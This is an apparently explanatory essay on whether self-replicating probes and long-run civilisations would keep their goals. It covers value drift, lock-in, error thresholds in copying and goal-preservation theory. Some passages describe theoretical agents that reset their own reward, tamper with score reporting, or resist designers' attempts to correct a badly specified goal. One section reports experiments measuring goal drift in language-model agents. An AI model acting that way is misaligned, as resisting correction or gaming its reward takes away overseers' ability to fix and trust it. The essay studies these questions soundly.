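# Would an optimiser spreading through the universe keep its values? Value drift, lock-in and the long-run future

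## What it would mean for a spreading optimiser to keep its values

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that lands on a planet or asteroid, builds a factory from local material and sends copies of itself to other stars, where each copy does the same. Nobody has built one, but researchers use the idea, often called a "von Neumann probe", to work out how far and how fast a civilisation could spread through space. If the builders gave the first probe the goal of putting a library in orbit around every star, would the billionth copy still have that goal?

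Some writers on the long-run future hold that a capable agent has reason to protect its goal, because a later self with a different goal would stop pursuing the present one, and that digital machines will have the means to protect theirs. Others expect variation and competition to decide what the settlers of the universe want, whatever the first of them wanted. The disagreement matters to anyone who hopes to influence the far future, since a goal that decays after a few thousand copyings preserves very little of what its makers intended.

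The probe may be small. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) took as their upper limit a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980, which weighs 500 tons and needs 500 years to copy itself. For their own calculations they used a 30-gram replicator, partly by analogy with the acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into an oak. They estimate that the data for the AI on board, including blueprints, would take up little more than a few grams. These figures are estimates of what known physics allows, and engineers are far from being able to build such a probe today.

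If every probe builds two more, thirty rounds of copying produce over a billion probes, yet the goal in any one of them has been copied only about thirty times. The number of copies in a lineage also depends on the route. A lineage that crosses the Milky Way, roughly 100,000 light-years wide, in hops of ten light-years goes through about ten thousand rounds of copying. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, which launches large numbers of probes straight at distant galaxies, covers far more distance with far fewer rounds.

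### Goals, methods and drift

An optimisation process is any system that reliably steers the world towards some outcomes over others. It will usually be an agent or a civilisation of agents. Saying that a probe "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it steers towards it. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent ultimately wants them. The library probe's function gives a galaxy a higher score the more libraries it contains.

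Terminal goals are what an agent wants for its own sake, and instrumental goals are what it wants as a means to them. Libraries are terminal for this probe, while metal, energy and a good launch site are instrumental. An agent's instrumental goals can be very different from its terminal goals. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) quotes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos to build computers for planning and fortifications for defence. So an observer who watches two probes strip an asteroid learns almost nothing about whether they share a terminal goal. Similarly, a probe that switches from solar power to fusion because its new star is dim still has the same terminal goal.

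Value drift is a change over time in the terminal goals of an agent, a lineage of copies or a civilisation that its earlier self did not choose. The last few words do a lot of work. A civilisation that revises its values through a process it endorsed beforehand has not drifted, and Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, makes the same exception when he defines goal preservation. Real cases are messier. Tomasik remarks that medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion and sexual freedom, and it is not obvious whether Europe chose that change or slid into it. (Effective altruists also use "value drift" more narrowly, for people who lose their motivation to do good, as in *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*. That is a different subject.)

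A civilisation may also have no utility function at all. Tomasik points out that economies and ecosystems consist of many parts that each pursue their own ends, and that even a single human brain is a collection of competing impulses. The values of such a civilisation can only be the mix of values among those with power, and that mix can change even if no individual's values do. Selection is one way this happens. Some values become more common because their holders survive, copy themselves or gain resources at a higher rate.

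### Lock-in

Drift might also end. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines what that would mean. A feature of the long-run future locks in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer possibilities have any real probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course but cannot foresee the weather or the DNA of people not yet born.

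Human extinction would be a lock-in event in this sense. So would the departure of many independent colonisation fleets in different directions, if nobody could ever coordinate them again. Their departure would lock in disunity but leave everyone's values free to change.

Finnveden and his co-authors therefore use a narrower term, global value lock-in. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt a value from outside it. Lock-in can be temporary, but it must last for millions of years and make a substantial difference to how valuable the future is. The surviving values need not be the original ones, so the library probe's descendants could settle permanently on something that has nothing to do with libraries. Tomasik finds it plausible that goals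 will drift a long way before anything fixes them, perhaps so far that the final values would look almost completely alien to people alive now.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in differently in *The Precipice* (2020), applying the word to a civilisation when key aspects of its future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors object that anyone using this definition has to specify for whom change is impossible, which is awkward when some of the beings in question were created because their makers wanted minds that would not want the change. They admit that their own definition also has a drawback, because it groups a rash decision to freeze today's best guess with a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already reflected for so long that it will probably not change its views. The philosopher William MacAskill objects to the term itself, for reasons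 related to how long early choices last.

### Four ways for the values in charge to change

The simplest way for values to change is through a faulty copy. A cosmic ray might flip a bit, or the factory might misread a file, and the new probe would leave with a goal slightly different from its parent's. Human institutions face a cruder version of this problem whenever a leader dies. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Forethought cites, argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

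An agent's goal can also change as it learns, even if the agent is never copied. If the goal is stored separately from the rest of the agent's thinking, as an explicit utility function, new facts and skills need not change it. Humans seem instead to store their values across a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that if advanced AI turns out the same way, we could not be confident that experience would never change its values. A probe with values stored this way would have to learn a great deal to run libraries around a million unfamiliar stars, and some of that learning might change its goals.

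In other cases, the mix of values changes without any individual changing its mind, because the holders of some values out-compete the holders of others. Agriculture may be a historical example. It drew people into larger and denser groups, which favoured hierarchical organisation, and values that tolerated hierarchy probably spread while egalitarian ones declined.

An outsider could also take over. Spanish conquistadors and their native allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century, and the Aztecs could not have prevented this by staying faithful to their own values. In space, the outsider could be a rival from the same planet or a civilisation with a separate origin.

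Each of the seven cases that follow tests one or more of these routes. The routes are worth distinguishing because a defence against one may be useless against another. For example, the economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 passage that Tomasik quotes, grants that designers might store an AI's values in small, redundant modules insulated from the rest of the system, and that those values might then drift much less from within. He still expects them to drift through competition and changes in who has influence.

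### When natural selection applies

Competition is the route that people most often describe in Darwinian terms, and *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin 1970) provides a well-known test for whether those terms fit. It reduces evolution by natural selection to three conditions: the members of a population differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differences in reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents in the relevant respect (inheritance). Without variation, selection has nothing to favour, and without differences in reproduction, every variant keeps its share of the population. Without inheritance, a successful variant's offspring are no more like it than anyone else's are, so its success does not make the variant more common in the next generation.

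Lewontin stressed that the conditions are very broad. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through genes, culture or a file in a probe's memory. Nor do they require a living thing. He describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who put RNA in a test tube with a copying enzyme and the necessary building blocks. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants, some of which copied faster. In the presence of a chemical that inhibits copying, one resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. After 41 minutes at those rates, the original would have doubled ten times and the mutant about twenty, leaving the mutant with over a thousand times as many descendants per starting molecule. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so the same variation can matter enormously in one environment and not at all in another.

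Selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. Probes would also differ in speed, so selection could act on them even if billions of unclaimed stars left them nothing to compete over.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, notes that Lewontin's original third condition is stricter than necessary because it requires reproductive success itself to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the population gets taller, even if height brings no advantage in the next generation. He also shows that counting offspring can be misleading when some types reproduce faster than others. Suppose every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Type A then grows by a factor of 2 per day and type B by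 a factor of √2, so after ten days a single type A individual has 1,024 descendants and a single type B individual has 32. Similarly, a lineage of probes that builds a library before a launcher grows more slowly than one that builds the launcher first, even if each probe eventually sends out just as many copies.

Exact copying would prevent selection within a lineage by removing the variation it needs. Lineages that started with different goals would still differ from each other. Whether those differences matter depends on whether a terminal goal affects how fast its holders spread. Much of the later argument is about that question.

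### Distance and time

No craft or signal can outrun light, and the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so anyone leaving now could reach only the galaxies within a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years, which encloses about 20 billion galaxies. A craft travelling at a constant speed could reach half the galaxies within its range in 30 billion years and 99 per cent of them in 100 billion. After about 150 billion years, each gravitationally bound group of galaxies will have lost all contact with the others. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that they would need revising if the acceleration does not continue.

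Contact fails much earlier for most colonies. Olson calculated that if a civilisation expands at a net speed of about 26 per cent of the speed of light, half of its final volume can never get even one message back to the home galaxy. As the expansion speed approaches that of light, the proportion rises to seven-eighths. No central authority could inspect or repair those colonies, so whatever keeps their goals intact has to travel with the probes.

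Olson also points out that expansion would go on forever if each newly settled galaxy had some reason of its own to settle the next, even if the reasons changed along the way. Physical models of expansion can therefore leave out goals. The three key parameters in the astronomer David Kipping's model, discussed in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), are the rate at which galaxies pass from "uninfected" to infected, the speed of the probes, and the date at which probes first appear. A civilisation could therefore fill the reachable universe and lose its values on the way. Ord treats this as a danger distinct from extinction, and adds that after a large enough change we might prefer to say that new civilisations had replaced the old one.

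### Five claims about the long run

In the Forethought paper, Finnveden and his co-authors set out the range of possible answers as five rival claims:

- A: Humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years.
- B: Darwinian pressure will spread intelligent life through the stars and rapidly mould it towards maximal reproductive fitness.
- C: Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some particular higher goal, such as the greatest happiness of all creatures.
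- D: The choices of intelligent life are deeply uncertain, and there will never be a time when anyone could predict what it will do over the next thousand years.
- E: It is possible to stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, but in many different shapes, so the long-run outcome depends on what happens early on.

If A is true, the library probe probably never leaves. If B is true, the probe's descendants keep libraries only as long as libraries do not slow them down. If C is true, the original goal is also lost, because learning replaces it with the one that every other thoughtful civilisation arrives at. The broad outcome is already settled under A, B and C, and under D it never will be. Only under E is the future path-dependent, meaning that early events that could easily have gone otherwise decide the outcome.

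Finnveden and his co-authors defend E as a claim about what becomes feasible with artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think D is unlikely but accept that one could reasonably argue for A, B or C. They also accept that one of the others could happen even if E is true. For example, almost nobody might choose to build an institution that its own founders could never change, even if they had the means.

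## An agent that changes its methods but keeps its goal

The first of the seven cases is the most favourable to preserving the original goal. A single capable agent has a utility function and understands itself well enough to predict what it would do with a different one. No rival is trying to displace it, and its copies are perfect. The standard view is that such an agent would almost never choose to change its goal, and much of the later argument for stable values builds on that view.

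### The argument for guarding a goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who alters its utility function so that it enjoys burning them. Before the change, the agent can foresee that it would destroy the books it used to collect. It evaluates that future with its current utility function, under which a burnt library is a terrible outcome, so it has good reason to keep the arsonist out. The altered agent would enjoy burning books, but that enjoyment adds nothing to the current evaluation, which is based on books, not on satisfaction.

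Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent picks the action that leads to the outcomes its present utility function scores highest.
2. Changing that function, or letting someone else change it, is one of the available actions.
3. A later self with a different function would steer towards different outcomes.
4. By the present function, those outcomes will usually score lower than what an unchanged later self would have brought about.
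5. So the agent will usually refuse the change.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the resulting motive "goal-content integrity" and applies it only to final goals, his term for terminal ones. He considers it in one sense more basic than survival, because software that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears if others with the same goal carry on. For a population of programs that swap memories and skills, he suggests that it may make more sense to count "teleological threads", processes that share a final value, than bodies or personalities. The library probe would accept being dismantled to make a better library-builder, but it would resist being replaced by a successor with a different final goal.

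Omohundro allows that a machine may start out with muddled goals, but he expects a self-improving one to organise them into a utility function. His *AGI-08 Talk* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) gives the example of a chess program whose owners also want it to play checkers. Before each move, the program has to choose which game to play, so it needs a way to weigh one against the other. A utility function puts both on a single scale. Omohundro appeals to the expected utility theorem from economics, according to which a rational agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of such a function.

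Bostrom's paper gives a reason to doubt that an agent would remove all its inconsistencies. An agent with inconsistent probabilities can lose money to a bookmaker who offers it bets that each look attractive and together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker loses little by staying inconsistent, and saves the effort of becoming consistent. Bostrom makes this point about beliefs, but it seems to hold for preferences too. A probe alone at its star will meet few agents that could exploit its inconsistencies.

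### The formal version

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises the argument. In its model, the agent acts, the environment returns a percept (whatever the agent observes next), and the cycle repeats. A utility function u gives each step a score between 0 and 1, based on everything that has happened so far. The value of a whole future is the discounted sum u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes earlier steps count for more.

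Unusually, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. If the agent selects the function it already has, it stays unmodified. Everitt and colleagues let the agent install any function at any time, which is more freedom than a real machine could have. They did this because an agent that does not misuse complete freedom would not misuse a more limited version either.

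Everitt and colleagues' main example is an agent rewarded for winning at chess. It discovers a bug in the text interface that lets it type a command resetting its utility function to 1, the maximum, whatever happens on the board. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future, and they compare three ways it might do this.

Invented numbers show the difference. Suppose γ is 0.9, honest play would earn an average of 0.6 per step, and an agent that no longer cared about chess would earn 0.1 per step by the original function. Over all the steps after the choice, the discounted total is 6 for a steady 0.6 per step, 1 for 0.1 per step, and 10 for 1 per step.

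| Type of agent | Function that scores the future | Expected future behaviour | Value of keeping the function | Value of resetting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whichever one it will have by then | Not decisive | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Plays on as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Stops trying to win | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent resets its utility function to give itself a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is optimal for any hedonistic agent, and they warn that in the worst case it would then care only about surviving to enjoy that score. The ignorant agent fails to see that it would act differently after changing itself, so it is indifferent to such changes and may damage its own goal by accident. They compare this to a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer.

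Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted. Its policy is the rule that selects its next action given everything that has happened so far. A theorem shows that if the agent's first policy is optimal by the original utility function, every later policy it adopts is also optimal by that function. If a successor policy would respond badly to even one possible percept, installing it would lower the expected score, because the agent gives every percept some probability. An optimal agent would pick a better policy instead. The successor it picks is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to the next choice.

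The theorem still allows harmless rewrites, such as faster code that produces the same behaviour. An earlier result in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered only agents that must expect a strict improvement before they modify themselves. Everitt and colleagues dropped that requirement, so their agent can choose any of the options it rates equally best and still keep its goal.

They openly acknowledge how much they assume, and call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". The agent must know which of its actions would modify it, and it must be optimal from the start, which no real machine is. Nobody else can alter its utility function, so the model omits the arsonist who motivated Omohundro's argument. The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports the score, since an agent can keep its goal and still feed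 itself false evidence of success.

The theorem also applies to functions that were specified badly. If the designers later tried to correct the original function, a realistic agent would resist. For example, if the makers of a library probe forgot to specify that the libraries should contain books, the probe would build empty libraries across the galaxy and resist attempts to change its goal.

### One goal at three stars

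An agent with a fixed goal can behave very differently from place to place. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates this with a model that divides the universe into regions, each with its own state and available actions. The agent's total utility is the sum of the regions' utilities, and it chooses the combination of actions that gives the highest total.

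Suppose three copies of the library probe arrive at a bright star, a dim star and a star that a rival also claims. Their utility function counts libraries. The following figures, again invented, show how many libraries each probe expects from its two best plans.

| Star | First plan | Second plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Solar collectors: 10 | Fusion plant: 7 | Solar collectors |
| Dim | Solar collectors: 2 | Fusion plant: 6 | Fusion plant |
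| Contested | Fight, with a 30 per cent chance of 10: 3 | Share the system: 4 | Share |

Now suppose the third probe learns that its rival has lost half its defences, and raises its estimate of victory to 50 per cent. Fighting is now worth five libraries and sharing is still worth four, so the probe attacks. Its goal is the same and only its estimate has changed, though its neighbour would see a shocking change of character. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion in general terms. The agents in their model trade and cooperate for as long as this brings in more than taking the resources by force. They also show that such an agent has no reason to spare a region whose state it does not care about, if it can extract resources there without a lasting loss. The probe would still take the asteroids around a star whose flares would destroy any library, and use them to build libraries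 elsewhere.

After a million years the three lineages might have different machines, languages and customs about war, and observers would probably call them three cultures. To find out whether their terminal goals had diverged, the observers would have to put a descendant of the dim-star probe at the contested star, with the same information and equipment as the local probe, and see whether it made the same choice. If it did, the lineages have adapted their beliefs and plans but kept their goal. Otherwise, something besides beliefs and plans has changed.

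### When it pays to change the goal

Omohundro and Bostrom both accept that an agent would sometimes choose a new goal. Their exceptions arise because the argument considers only how a utility function guides behaviour, while the function is also a physical object that other agents can inspect, that takes up space, and that the agent may have preferences about. Everitt and colleagues exclude most of these complications by assuming that neither the agent's percepts nor its utilities depend on how it has modified itself.

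Bargains are the most important exception. Two probes at the same star might both gain from dividing it up, but each fears that the other will break the agreement once it has the stronger fleet. Bostrom suggests that such an agent could adopt honouring its past commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. This change serves its present goal because a reliable half of the star is worth more than a war. Threats can also give an agent reason to change its goals. Omohundro's example is an agent that adds a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and shows it to a potential attacker. An agent could also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody would try it. Others may also reward an agent for having a certain goal simply because they prefer that it have that goal.

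A sincere change of this kind is hard to undo. Once a probe values keeping its word, it will do so even if its partner becomes helpless, and it will resist attempts to restore its old values, for the same reasons as the book-loving agent. This is not value drift as defined here, because the earlier self chose it. But a lineage that struck one bargain at each star could pick up thousands of commitments as it crossed the galaxy, and the founders might be dismayed by the total. A sufficiently far-sighted agent would take the later bargains into account before making the first, but a clever agent without that foresight might not.

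An agent also has reason to delete part of its utility function if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. Suppose the memory for the probe's rules about libraries around neutron stars uses resources that could have built 0.001 libraries per star. If the rules save one library at every ten-thousandth star, they are worth only 0.0001 libraries per star, so the probe would do better by deleting the rules. This is risky if the probe has misjudged how common neutron stars are, because its descendants will not know what they have lost. The same trade-off applies to protecting a goal. An agent might accept a small chance of corruption if better protection would use too many of the resources it wants for libraries.

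Some goals refer to themselves. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to become an agent motivated by compassion, which it can do only by changing what motivates it. A more practical version is a goal that refers to later reflection, such as "do whatever our founders would want after a thousand years of careful thought". If the utility function stays fixed and refers to the founders' considered wishes, the agent wants to learn those wishes because this helps it to satisfy them. Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning instead overwrites the utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning, since further learning would threaten its current goal.

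Bostrom's last exception is an agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere are choosing. It might adopt the goal of helping them, because doing so would be evidence that they have adopted the goal of helping it. Bostrom adds that it could get the same benefit by keeping its old goal and always acting as if it had the new one.

### Do capable minds have fixed goals at all?

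In "why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?", a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected to the argument's starting point. It assumes that an artificial mind has a single terminal goal in a kind of outer wrapper, which directs everything the mind can do and never changes, whatever the mind learns. Nostalgebraist asked why we should expect a highly intelligent system to have this structure, when humans, the most generally intelligent systems we know, don't appear to have it.

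People do little to guard their values. They move to cities, join professions and take up religions knowing that the experience may change what they care about, and most don't seem very worried. Bostrom discusses someone who doesn't like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake.

He offers several ways to reconcile this with goal-content integrity. People often don't know exactly what their values are, so when they seem to change their values, they may be discovering what they already valued. The future parent may already place a final value on becoming someone who loves another person in that way, or on having the experiences that go with it. And people with inconsistent goals may want to revise some of them to reduce the conflict.

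These replies prevent human behaviour from ever counting as evidence against the argument, because one can describe any change of values as satisfying some deeper value that was there all along. A better reply is that humans lack the means to protect their values. Nobody can read their own values directly from their brain or make a backup of them. Where people can see a large change coming, they do resist it. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children, even if it were guaranteed to make them happier. So the human evidence seems to show only that creatures with vague goals and poor tools guard their goals weakly.

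The theorem by Everitt and colleagues shows what a realistic agent with a utility function would do, but it doesn't answer nostalgebraist's main question, which is whether a capable system would be that type of agent. Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee stable goals, since their hedonistic agent is a perfectly competent optimiser that abandons its original goal at the first opportunity. The structure that keeps goals stable must either be built in by designers or emerge through some process by which an untidy mind settles on it.

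An agent whose goals drift might eventually settle on one and keep it. It can easily drift away from a goal that doesn't lead it to resist changes to its goals, but it will probably keep one that does. Given enough time, it should therefore end up with a goal of the second kind. This is a decent argument that its goals would eventually become stable, but a poor one that its original goal would survive, since it could settle on a very different one. The agent might also decide to protect a method of revising its goals instead of any particular goal, in which case its later values could change a great deal without counting as drift.

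### Goals in a file and goals in habits

The disagreement partly depends on where a mind keeps its goal: in an explicit utility function, or spread through its habits of thought. An explicit function can be a component of its own, which scores the outcomes that other components predict, and a technician can compare it with the original. (Whether it also survives copying is a separate problem.)

A mind that acquired its goals through training may have no separate component that stores them. In an artificial neural network, the same numbers can encode facts, skills and inclinations, so ten thousand years of practice at mining might also alter what a probe pursues. There would be no goal file in which to check for the change, and the probe might not notice it either. An agent can refuse a change of goal only if it recognises it as one, and an adjustment such as digging slightly deeper on metal-rich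 asteroids does not look like a change of goal.

In Everitt and colleagues' formal model, a standard learning algorithm does not count as self-modifying, even though its responses change with practice. The model treats it as following a single policy throughout, one that takes its growing experience as an input. The theorem assumes that this policy was optimal from the beginning, so it cannot rule out that an imperfect learner that practises one thing for long enough comes to care about it for its own sake.

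Designers could perhaps give the probe a separate goal file if its goal were to build libraries. For anything resembling human values, the file would be extremely hard to write, and designers would probably have to let the machine learn much of its content from examples or argument. A system that can work out what its goal ought to be can presumably keep doing so after its makers want it to stop. If it stops too early, it will carefully preserve a half-learned goal. The design that refers to the founders' considered wishes avoids some of this difficulty, because further learning then changes only the agent's beliefs about those wishes. But someone still has to specify who the founders are and what counts as careful thought, and a probe that has travelled for a million years will have only its records to consult.

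### When the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent's goal can lose its meaning even if the file that stores it never changes. A utility function describes outcomes in terms taken from the agent's model of the world, its ontology. In "Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems" (2011), Peter de Blanc asks what happens when the agent replaces that model with a better one. The new model may contain nothing that corresponds to the goal's original terms.

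Suppose that the library probe's first model of the sky contains two kinds of large object, stars and planets, and that its function awards one point for each star with a library. Later the probe learns about brown dwarfs, which are heavier than planets but too light to sustain ordinary hydrogen fusion. The old function doesn't specify whether they count as stars. "Star" could mean any object that has ever undergone fusion, or only one that fuses hydrogen steadily. Both definitions classify every object in the old catalogue the same way, but they differ on billions of new ones.

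That example is mild, since the probe could build libraries around brown dwarfs to be safe. The problem would be more serious if its function assigned value to readers and its improved science no longer divided the world into readers and other things. A mind that ran on a shared computer and borrowed half its memories from neighbouring minds might count as one reader, several or none.

For simple models with a finite number of states, De Blanc looks for a mapping between the old model and the new one that makes their states respond as similarly as possible to the agent's actions. The agent then uses this mapping to transfer its old scores to the new model. This works well if the new model is roughly a more detailed version of the old one. If the new model has a fundamentally different structure, several mappings may fit about equally well but lead to different behaviour.

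Bostrom remarks in a note that an agent might change how it represents its goal to transpose it into a new ontology. But the goal-preservation argument gives the agent little guidance on how to do this. Under that argument, the agent judges a proposed change by its present goal, which assigns no scores to outcomes described in the new ontology. Two probes could therefore start with identical files, make the same scientific discovery a thousand light-years apart, and translate their goal differently, each believing that it had been faithful. The founders could avoid this by finishing most of their science before launching anything, or by including instructions for translation along with the goal. Neither would help with a discovery so strange that the instructions also needed translating.

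### Measured drift in language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure what they call goal drift in existing language-model agents. These are programs in which a language model repeatedly reads its instructions and a record of everything so far, then decides what to do next.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four such agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions gave each agent a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 steps, each representing a quarter of trading, the agent received news stories and emails that pushed it towards the opposite goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score measures how far this pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent spends in line with its goal. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent, for example, gives a score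 of 0.2.

When Arike and colleagues stated the goal plainly, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. The two models usually considered more capable, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9, so greater capability did not by itself reduce drift. Drift fell sharply in every case when the researchers also told the agent that this was its "one and only goal".

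In another version of the experiment, the agent was like a probe that has to gather resources before it can build anything. Its real goal was to cut emissions, but it had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs. Even after 64 steps of profit-seeking, it drifted only slightly, by failing to sell some of its old holdings. In general, the agents were worse at selling old investments than at choosing new ones.

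Arike and colleagues also tried to find the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the cause. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier responses with random text, drift increased with the number of such responses, which suggests that the agents were partly imitating their earlier behaviour. However, most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

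Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund experiment with models from 2025. Every model except the older GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and had them take over from it. Several carried on in the wrong direction. Some others seemed to recognise the correct goal but still failed to pursue it effectively, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a second simulation, where the agents prioritised patients in a hospital emergency department, most models recovered much better after a similar handover. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may be the main reason.

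In one test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the opening instructions halfway through to give the agent the opposite objective. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stuck with the old one. The researchers could not tell whether these models had overlooked the change or chosen to ignore it. Other agents readily copied a predecessor's mistakes, so it seems at least as likely that these models were imitating their own earlier behaviour as that they were protecting a goal.

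Drift in these systems also seems to build up unevenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes tests in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business, with runs of more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The more capable models made money in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with how full the model's memory was. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) adds that a single drift score can fail to distinguish between an agent whose goal is missing from what it later reads and one that still has the goal but has lost track of which object it refers to. These two failures need different repairs, and a probe could suffer from both.

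We can learn very little about a library probe from these experiments. Arike and colleagues studied only goals that came from written instructions, as they acknowledge. None of their agents had a separate utility function, and none could examine and reject a proposed change to its goal, which is the situation the goal-preservation argument is about. High drift scores are evidence against storing a goal as one paragraph in a growing transcript, which an engineer who wanted the goal to last for a billion years would not do.

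Low scores are no more reassuring. Menon and colleagues ran each model ten times for 30 steps, which gives 300 steps per model. Even if each step were an independent test, a model with a perfect record could still have a failure rate of up to about 1 per cent per step. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, and each round of copying carried the same risk as a step, a lineage that crossed the Milky Way in ten thousand rounds would arrive with its goal intact about once in 22,000 attempts.

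## Machines that copy an error-checked goal from star to star

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent per round would be very high for an ordinary computer copying a file. So suppose the builders of the library probe store its goal in a separate file rather than in its habits. Every probe starts with the same file, learning doesn't alter it, and nobody wants to change it, but the probes still have to copy it at star after star. Could copying errors alone make them build something else?

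The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman thought mutation so dangerous that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating probes. A mutant might destroy its makers, or convert the whole galaxy into copies of itself. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, replies by comparing probes with human cells. Filling the galaxy takes about 10¹¹ replications, roughly one per star, while a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. If probes were only as reliable as cells, the risk of a runaway mutant anywhere in the galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's lifetime risk of cancer. The comparison is loose because it counts only mutants that multiply out of control, and a probe's goal could also change while it went on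 replicating at the usual pace.

### How many errors a lineage can bear

*Suppression of errors in collectively coded information* (2025) lists the stages by which cells limit errors in copying DNA: the copying enzyme favours the matching building block, a proofreading step cuts out wrong ones, and repair enzymes later fix many of the remaining mismatches. Many RNA viruses copy themselves without proofreading. *Viral Evolution Under Physical Constraints* (2025) explains that their mutation rates are orders of magnitude higher than those of cells, and that a viral population is a cloud of related variants with no single genome.

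The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much error such a population can survive. Suppose a genome has L sites and the copying process gets each one wrong with probability u. A copy is then perfect with probability (1 − u)ᴸ. Suppose also that the original type makes s copies in the time its mutants take to make one. The original persists only if

s(1 − u)ᴸ > 1

If the left side is smaller than 1, mutation destroys the original type faster than its advantage can replace it, which biologists call an error catastrophe. For a small u, the longest sustainable genome has about ln(s)/u sites. *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (2024) defines the error threshold as this maximum length for a given error rate. With one error per hundred sites and an s of 2.7, the limit is about 100 sites. *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025)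 gives a similar length for early replicating molecules with high mutation rates. It also points out that a molecule that short cannot encode any known error-correcting enzyme, so it is unclear how early genomes grew long enough to be copied accurately.

Eigen's inequality is especially hard to satisfy for goals. Selection preserves a bacterium's copying genes because bacteria with broken ones leave fewer descendants. But a probe whose goal has changed from building libraries to building observatories may replicate as fast as its parent. In that case s equals 1, and any error rate above zero breaks the inequality. Selection will not remove the altered goals, so the copying process has to be accurate enough to preserve the original goal without it.

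### Votes, codes and fingerprints

Digital copying can be that good. Suppose that each probe carries a program of 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, or one exabyte. A written goal would need far less, but Finnveden and his co-authors at Forethought suggest storing values as whole minds, which a later civilisation could consult about cases that no written goal had covered. If copying gets one bit in 10¹⁵ wrong, each new probe starts with 8,000 errors.

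If the parent makes three independent copies and the new probe takes the majority value for each bit, a bit comes out wrong only if at least two copies are wrong at the same place. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is about 3 × (10⁻¹⁵)². With five copies, at least three must be wrong at the same place. There are ten ways to choose those three, so the probability is about 10 × (10⁻¹⁵)³.

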